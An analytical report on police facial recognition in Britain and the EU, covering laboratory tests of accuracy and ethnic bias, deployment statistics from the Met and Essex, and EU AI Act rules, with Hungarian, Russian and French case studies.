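The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has carried out most of the official tests. Its newest results for a live system are in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which covers software that Essex Police use.

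| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | Strangers flagged, watchlist of 180,000 | Strangers flagged, watchlist of 1,800 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 83 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 190 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 570 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 2,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83% | None | Under 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts in the test from 48 to two, but the software then missed 13% of the people it should have recognised, up from 6%.

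Doubling the watchlist roughly doubles the number of people the software wrongly flags, but barely changes its chance of recognising a wanted person. The laboratory used this rule to estimate the last column of the table. By the same rule, the Met's lists of more than 15,000 people would produce about seven times as many false alerts as Essex's lists of about 2,200, if both forces used the same software and threshold.

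Scores from different facial recognition products are not comparable. The Met's threshold of 0.64 is a setting in NeoFace, software made by the Japanese company NEC. Essex once said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally, but that figure came from a test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

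### Tests of the live systems

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's software for the National Physical Laboratory. In July and August 2022, 401 actors, extras and teenage police cadets each walked past police cameras about ten times during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. They walked among some 132,000 members of the public.

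At a threshold of 0.6, NEC's software recognised volunteers on 89% of passes. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would have wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The differences between ethnic groups and between the sexes were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often than white or Asian people. At 0.64, it wrongly flagged nobody. A police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, correctly emphasises that the software has thresholds with no significant differences, but each force chooses its own threshold.

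For the 2026 test of Corsight's software, the laboratory replayed the video from 2022. At a threshold of 55, which Essex uses, the software wrongly flagged only three of the 401 volunteers: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published averages imply that the software mistook the woman for somebody else on about half of her walks, producing five of the seven false alerts. If she lived near a permanent camera, officers might stop her repeatedly.

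The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 55 and called the software equitable. But only three people had false alerts, so the test could have missed even a large difference. At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers had false alerts, and the rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white men and women. The differences between groups were statistically significant at that threshold, and the same bias may well exist at 55.

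The system missed far more people in a field test in Essex. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while officers were using the cameras. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. The laboratory's video was filmed on bright summer days, and its staff had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. The Cambridge team worked in the first half of 2025, possibly with an older version of the software. Its figure better reflects how well the system worked for Essex officers at the time, because it came from their own cameras.

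The system recognised Black actors on the watchlist more often than those from other ethnic groups, and men more often than women. A Black person on a watchlist is therefore more likely to be caught when walking past than a white person on the same list. Four of the six false matches were also of Black people, although only a quarter of the actors were Black. If every actor were equally likely to be falsely matched, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

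Essex paused its deployments because of the possible bias. The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55 to reduce the difference in recognition rates, but the laboratory considered 55 and higher settings fair. A lower threshold might treat wanted people more equally, but it would flag more innocent people, and the people wrongly flagged in the laboratory's tests were disproportionately Black. Essex took advice from the police's chief scientific adviser, kept 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. It has since scanned 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests without a false match, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

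### Why the same errors sound rare or common

In 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts for the year, or about one for every 290,000 faces. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1.2% of alerts were wrong.

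British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and had one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The force flagged innocent people about as rarely as the Met did, but made no correct matches.

Dividing the false alerts by the number of people scanned gives a tiny figure, because almost all passers-by are innocent and the software correctly ignores them. A commuter wondering whether she will be stopped by mistake needs this figure. An officer about to stop her needs the false alerts as a share of all alerts, which shows how far to trust the next alert and depends heavily on how many wanted people pass the camera.

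The base-rate formula from the opening section can be applied to a real deployment. At the busiest deployment listed on its website, Essex Police scanned 32,976 faces against a watchlist of 2,275 people. The system produced 15 alerts, and the force counted all of them as correct.

- **Correct alerts.** Fifteen out of 32,976 is 0.0455% of the people scanned. This is p × d, the share of people who are wanted multiplied by the detection rate.
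- **Expected false alerts.** For a list of this length, the laboratory's estimate works out at about one false alert per 45,000 innocent people, or 0.0022%.
- **Share of alerts that are right.** 0.0455 ÷ (0.0455 + 0.0022) is about 95%.

At that rate the force should expect less than one false alert a day, so having none is unsurprising. The number of wanted people the system missed is much less certain. At the laboratory's detection rate of 89%, about 17 wanted people would have walked past and the system would have missed two. At the Cambridge rate of 50.7%, about 30 would have walked past and it would have missed 15.

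The force's total for faces scanned may also be wrong. It reports four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces", which is about 1,400 faces per deployment, but the 16 deployments listed individually average more than 17,000. Big Brother Watch says 2.5 million people were scanned in Essex before the pause. The false alert rate would be one per 27,000 faces using the force's total, or one per 625,000 using Big Brother Watch's.

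### Whom the Met wrongly flagged

The Met recorded ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, the period covered by its most recent annual report. None led to an arrest, and eight involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black. If the same share of those scanned were Black, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten random false alerts would be roughly one in 260,000. Even at 40%, the chance would be only about one in 80. The Met's reassurance therefore holds only if Black people made up about half of those scanned, or if the Met tested something else.

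The software may not be the only cause. If many of the people on a watchlist are Black, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it, even if the software works equally well on every face. The Met could investigate this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimates for the crowds it scans.

### Bias in the national database search

Retrospective facial recognition compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, with stored photographs to look for the same face. British forces can search more than 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, describes a test of the Cognitec software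 that the database uses.

The laboratory used the volunteers' photographs from 2022 and a database of about 180,000 images. When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Its bias appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, when it sometimes returned a stranger's photograph.

| Person in the search picture | Searches returning a stranger, threshold 0.8 | Searches returning a stranger, threshold 0.7 |
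|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White woman | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Black man | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian man | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian woman | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 71.6% |

The main danger is to people who are wrongly matched, who may become suspects and are usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the picture. Real searches could produce many more false candidates than the test did at the same threshold, because the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database. CCTV stills are also often of lower quality than the test photographs.

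The mix of people the police search for also affects who is wrongly matched. In the test, which used roughly equal numbers from each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong people ranked first at a threshold of 0.7. The laboratory calculated that if the searches had reflected the ethnicity and sex of people the police arrest, Black women's share would have fallen to 9% and Asian men's would have been 27%.

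Police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, according to DESIblitz, citing an investigation by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed this a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing possible matches from 56% to 14%.

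That fall does not show how many useful leads the forces lost, because many of the missing matches may have been strangers. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 cut the share of searches that returned a stranger from 32.6% to 0.2%, while the detection rate fell only from 99.8% to 97.4%. The detection rate would probably fall further with blurred CCTV stills, so the forces' concern may have been justified. They could have checked by following up a random sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

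The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late November 2025, more than a year after police leaders did. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

In November 2026 the Home Office announced a new retrospective facial recognition algorithm, which it described as "highly accurate and without bias" and which forces can start using in 2027. It did not name the product, but it is probably the Idemia software that the Home Office plans to use in a national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested that software in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Within a certain range of thresholds, it made no mistakes on the same photographs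 that had exposed the bias in Cognitec's software.

That is a great improvement, but a perfect score on good photographs of 401 people cannot establish that the software is free of bias. When the laboratory set a much stricter threshold, the software recognised 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The Home Office would need to repeat the test with poor CCTV images and a much larger database to find out how the software performs in ordinary investigations.

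### Do officers correct the software?

The Home Office's summary of the Cognitec test, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, reports that the police are confident their training and procedures protect the public from the bias. The laboratory did not test whether they do, because it left human review out of its evaluations of Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight.

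Reviewing matches is hard because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. In an Australian experiment with software for screening passport applications, people choosing from its lists of possible matches made mistakes more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although highly trained specialists did much better.

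The best evidence from British streets dates from 2018 and 2019, when outside researchers observed six of the Met's trial deployments. The software produced 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped 22, 14 of whom had been misidentified. Officers had therefore caught some of the software's mistakes but acted on many others. False alerts are much rarer now, but the police's published totals do not show whether officers have become better at spotting them.

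Shaun Thompson's experience in 2024 suggests that an officer who doubts a match may still act on it. Officers can also miss a wrong match when they have more time to check. Wilding and Booth describe how police wrongly arrested a man over a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. Retrospective facial recognition software had mistaken him for another person of South Asian heritage.

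CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, advises police to check where the person was, look for other evidence, ask a second trained person to compare the faces, and record these checks. The records would let inspectors count how often officers reject a match and how often they wrongly accept one. The article concerns inspectors' findings on 291,341 police searches. If officers wrongly accepted a stranger in 1% of that many searches, they would pursue about 2,900 innocent people.

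### Arrests and crime in Croydon

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried cameras fixed to lampposts and other existing structures in Croydon, south London. It ran 24 operations and made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reported that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert.

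These arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. Ordinary policing had failed to find one 36-year-old woman for more than 20 years after she missed a court date over an assault in 2004, when she was about 15. Another person arrested was a man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November, but detectives might soon have found him anyway. To judge what the cameras added, the Met would need to compare them with the same number of officers looking for the same people by other means.

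Live facial recognition leads to arrests for a wide range of offences. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests in the Met's last reporting year were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the police mainly use the technology to arrest people for theft rather than violent crime. Both claims could be true. Catching thieves is also worthwhile, but ministers have promoted the technology mostly as a way to catch rapists.

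The Home Office also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. A before-and-after comparison can't show why crime fell. If crime had also fallen by 8% in similar town centres without cameras, for example, the cameras could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of the drop.

The choice of Croydon weakens the comparison. The Met picked it partly because its crime rate was high, and places chosen after a bad year often improve anyway. The Met had also used facial recognition vans there before the trial, so the earlier period also included some use of the technology. The force accepted that seasonal patterns and other policing can affect crime, according to Lawyer Monthly. Comparing the same months in two years removes most of the seasonal effect, but not the effects of extra patrols or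 a wider fall in crime.

The cameras also ran for only about 100 hours, a little over 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. They could still have reduced crime if the people arrested were prolific offenders, or if other offenders stayed away because they did not know when the cameras were on. Some may have committed crimes elsewhere instead, which a count limited to the area would miss.

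The Cambridge researchers found no noticeable impact on crime in Essex during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The result is still plausible, since a van that visits a town for a few hours might have too small an effect on crime to measure.

A randomised trial would give a much better answer. The Met could list 40 similar hotspots, randomly choose 20 to get cameras, and send the same number of officers to each hotspot. Independent analysts who had published their method beforehand could then compare crime in both groups and in the surrounding streets.

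## Facial recognition under the EU AI Act

British police may scan faces in public under rules they mostly wrote themselves, whereas the EU starts from a ban. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, prohibits a few uses of AI and imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live biometric surveillance completely, but the deal it reached with national governments that December allowed the police some exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

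### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 prohibits law enforcement bodies from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in places open to the public. This means identifying people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces, voices or ways of walking with a database. A passport gate does not count because it only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport. "Real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

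The police may use live identification if it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of crime, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

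The listed crimes include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not shoplifting, ordinary burglary or overstaying a visa.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls all three exceptions narrow, but the terrorism exception looks wider than the others. A search for a murder suspect ends when the police find him, but a government can describe a terrorist attack as foreseeable for years, as France has done to justify storing everyone's communications data.

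### Conditions for using an exception

Suppose a man has abducted a girl in Ghent. The police have his photograph and think he will leave by train. They have to meet several conditions before they can use facial recognition to search for him at the stations.

1. Belgium must already have a law that allows this use. Each country decides whether to adopt all the exceptions, some of them or none.
2. The police must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it afterwards.
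3. A judge, or an independent authority with binding powers, must approve this particular search and limit its duration, its area and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start first, but must apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.
4. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, on the system's output alone.
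5. They must notify the data protection authority and the national body that enforces the AI Act.

These conditions reduce the number of people sought, but the cameras still scan every passenger. Shorter watchlists produce fewer false alerts. With the same software and threshold, a watchlist as long as the Met's would produce roughly 15,000 times as many false alerts as a watchlist of one face.

Governments choose which of the AI Act's exceptions to adopt, so the rules could vary across the EU. An expert raised this risk in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. For example, the police might be able to use facial recognition to search for a kidnapper at a station on one side of a border, but not at the next stop on the other side.

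### Searching recorded pictures

The EU AI Act's rules on facial recognition are much looser when police search recordings afterwards than when they identify people in real time. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) contrasts the two uses.

| | Live identification | Retrospective identification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed, as a high-risk use |
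| Crimes for which police may look for a suspect | The 16 listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Outside approval | Before each use, or an application within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, but not to identify an unknown suspect for the first time |
| Date the rules apply | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for first identifications covers one of the most common police searches. If a shop's camera films a burglar, an officer can compare the burglar's face with stored photographs without asking anyone outside the force. She needs approval to then search a month of station footage for the man she has identified.

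The AI Act also forbids untargeted retrospective searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt its police if it considers this rule disproportionate. Makers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it, but the Act sets no minimum.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation took effect that postponed many of the high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date for biometric systems as 2 December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Until the postponed rules apply, the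 main limits on retrospective searches are national law and the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for the police. The directive allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The German plans to compare photographs with images from the internet also concern retrospective searches.

Whether the ban applies therefore depends on how long the police wait. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) tre a delay as long enough to avoid the ban at least when the person has probably left the place. If the police film a woman at a demonstration at three o'clock, they need one of the exceptions to run her picture through the system at five past three, but not at nine, when she is at home. A live match is more dangerous in that officers can stop her on the spot, but waiting six hours doesn't make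 the state any less able to record her politics.

### When an intelligence service uses the same cameras

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever organisation carries out the work.

Suppose the police install face-matching software on a station's cameras and use it to find a murder suspect. The next month, the country's domestic intelligence service uses the same software and cameras to learn who is meeting a suspected foreign spy.

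| Rule | Police in March | Intelligence service in April |
|---|---|---|
| The ban and its exceptions | Applies | Falls away |
| Approval of each search | The AI Act requires it | Only if national law requires it |
| Impact assessment, registration and notification | The AI Act requires them | Only if national law requires them |
| The maker's duties on accuracy, from December 2027 | Apply | Still apply to the product, because the maker also sells it for police work |
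| The European Convention on Human Rights | Applies | Applies |
| The national constitution and surveillance laws | Apply | Apply |

The protection that remains in April varies from country to country. A strong constitutional court and an intelligence watchdog with access to the system's logs might protect people as much as the AI Act would. A country with a vague surveillance law may offer little protection beyond the Convention, which people can usually enforce in Strasbourg only after years in the national courts.

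Governments defend the Act's national security exemption mainly by citing the EU's founding treaty, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble also cites the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already cover it. Critics reply that the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. They also fear that a government could classify the policing of climate protests or strikes as national security.

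The treaty is a good reason to leave the spy case to national law, but a weaker reason for an exclusion that can also cover police officers and private contractors and doesn't define national security. The exclusion applies only when a system is used "exclusively" for national security, so if the police also wanted the April results for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act would apply to that use. But the authority that enforces the Act would have to find out about that use, and nobody has to notify it of a search that the government classes as national security.

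### Hungary's law against Pride

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's National Assembly passed *Act III of 2025*, which banned assemblies that broke a 2021 prohibition on showing children content about homosexuality or changing sex. The Hungarian president's office defended the law as protecting children's moral development. The law made it an infraction, a minor offence, to keep taking part in a banned assembly after the police had announced the ban at the scene. It also let the authorities use facial recognition to identify suspects in any infraction. Previously, they could use it only for crimes and for infractions punishable by confinement.

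*Legal analysis*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, explains how the search works. The police send a still from their footage to a national system, which compares the face with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The system returns the five closest matches, and the police decide which, if any, is the suspect. The standard procedure instead requires two forensic experts to agree independently on a match, so people suspected of the least serious offences get the weakest check. If the five matches are different people, at least four of them are wrong, and if the marcher is a visiting Austrian with no Hungarian papers, all five are probably wrong.

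Nobody outside the state knows how often Hungary's facial recognition system makes mistakes. The authorities refused to disclose the system's accuracy rate when the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked for it. Police bodies said they did not collect figures on wrongful identifications. *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written for the United Nations by Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, reports these replies. It adds that marchers could be fined up to €500 and could not lawfully hide from the cameras, because covering one's face at a protest is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

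EDRi argues that the Hungarian law breaches Article 5. None of the exceptions covers marching in a parade. The main difficulty is whether the searches happen in real time. EDRi points out that officers can open infraction proceedings on the spot and connect directly to the system, and that the law does not make them wait until the march is over. This is a good argument that the law permits prohibited searches, but it does not prove that the police made any. EDRi acknowledged that it was still trying to confirm how the police worked in practice. It also had to argue that an infraction counts as law enforcement, since the ban refers to criminal offences. Its case on this point is strong, because European courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label, and organising a banned assembly was a crime anyway.

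Budapest Pride went ahead that June as a city council event and drew an estimated quarter of a million people. The police did not intervene, and the authorities announced that they would not pursue participants. It is unclear whether they ran anyone's picture through the system. The size of the crowd suggests that the threat backfired, but nobody can count the people who stayed at home because of it. In the smaller city of Pécs, the police banned the march and questioned its organiser as a criminal suspect. Prosecutors charged him and the mayor of Budapest in early 2026. *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) reports that the authorities later dropped the proceedings over Budapest Pride.

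Viktor Orbán, whose government had proposed the law, lost power in the April 2026 election. The same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 prohibition violated EU law. The police accepted the 2026 Budapest Pride, but the assembly ban and the wider facial recognition power were still in force on 18 June, when civil society groups called for their repeal in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026).

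On 13 October the new parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law (Meduza, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions*, 2026). The bill passed by 139 votes to 51 and amended six laws (Vajdaság MA, *Elfogadta a magyar parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt*, 2026). It is unclear whether the bill also repealed the assembly ban or the facial recognition power. The assembly ban depends on the wording of the child protection law, so it should now be much harder to use against Pride even if it survives. The facial recognition power does not depend on that wording, so unless parliament has repealed it separately, the police can still use it against people suspected of any minor offence, including jaywalking or joining some other banned protest.

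### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Convention on Human Rights protects protesters whether the police use facial recognition on them in real time or afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights first considered the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester in *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided on 4 July 2023.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. Glukhin said the police used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures, then used live facial recognition to find him in the underground a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

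Glukhin could not prove how the police had found him, because Russian law did not require them to record their use of facial recognition or tell him about it. The judges accepted his account, since the government did not deny it and offered no other explanation. If courts required proof in such cases, a state could defeat a claim by keeping no records.

The court unanimously found breaches of Article 8, on privacy, and Article 10, on freedom of expression. It said that national law must contain detailed rules on the scope and use of facial recognition and strong safeguards against abuse, and that the need for safeguards is greatest for live systems. Russian law allowed the police to process biometric data in connection with any kind of judicial proceedings. The judges criticised it for setting no limits on:

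- the situations in which the police could use facial recognition
- the purposes they could use it for
- the people they could look for
- the sensitive information they could process

Nor could the judges find any procedure for authorising searches, rules on examining and storing the data, independent supervision or an effective remedy.

The judges decided the case mainly on proportionality. Glukhin had endangered nobody, and they held that using such an intrusive technique against a peaceful protester was incompatible with the values of a democratic society. On that reasoning, Hungary would have found it very hard to defend using facial recognition to identify Pride marchers, even hours after the march. The judgment gives less guidance on searches for murder suspects, and it does not require a judge to approve each search.

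### French cameras that look for events

France has tested camera software designed to detect events in a crowd without identifying anyone. A May 2023 law, passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, allowed police and transport operators to test it at sporting, cultural and festive events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The law prohibits facial recognition, any processing of biometric data and automatic links with other files.

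The software could look for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people in closed areas, someone on the ground after a fall, surges in a crowd, overcrowding and fire. If it detected one, it alerted an operator, who decided what to do.

The law also required an independent evaluation. The evaluation committee, chaired by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in early 2025 that performance varied widely with the task, the place and the camera's position. The software was fairly good at detecting people in off-limits areas or going the wrong way, particularly in enclosed spaces such as metro corridors. It had more trouble judging the density of large crowds, and did poorly at detecting fires and falls. The national railway, SNCF, received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 (about 8%) were useful. The remaining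 80 or so were presumably for real objects that did not matter, such as a bag whose owner was standing nearby.

These results are more informative than almost any other government has published on automated surveillance, because they separate the tasks the software did well from those it did badly. Parliament could have kept only the useful alerts, but in March 2025, shortly before the trial was due to expire, it voted to extend the whole trial until March 2027. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill, which concerned security on public transport. In 2026 the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps revived the trial until the end of 2027.

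The AI Act's ban does not apply to this software because the software does not identify people. Campaigners worry that the police could later add face matching to the same cameras. Both French law and Article 5 would require new legislation for this, but the cameras, computers and trained operators would already be in place. The present system also affects some people more than others, because software that detects a person on the ground will repeatedly flag people who sleep in stations.

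### A British deployment under EU rules

The Metropolitan Police could not lawfully run an ordinary facial recognition deployment in Brussels or Lyon. Its watchlists include suspected thieves and people wanted by the courts for offences that are not on the EU's list. One of its senior officers approves the deployment, whereas the EU requires approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Met would have to replace its watchlist with particular people sought for one of the permitted purposes, and show why it needed to look for them at that place and time.

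The EU's approach also has a drawback. Many of the people the Met arrests using live facial recognition would not have qualified as targets under Article 5, so police in the EU have to find suspects such as prolific shoplifters in other ways.

The UK and EU systems are closer on retrospective searches. Police officers in Manchester and Milan can both compare a burglar's picture with their national database without outside approval. From December 2027, the Italian police will have additional duties to document their searches and check matches. Neither system sets a maximum error rate.

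Police in an EU country may not use live facial recognition to look for suspects unless its parliament has passed a law allowing it. The British Parliament has never passed such a law, but the Met has been scanning faces since 2016. The government's planned framework would give Britain a specific statute and a watchdog, but the police would still not need a judge's permission to deploy the technology.
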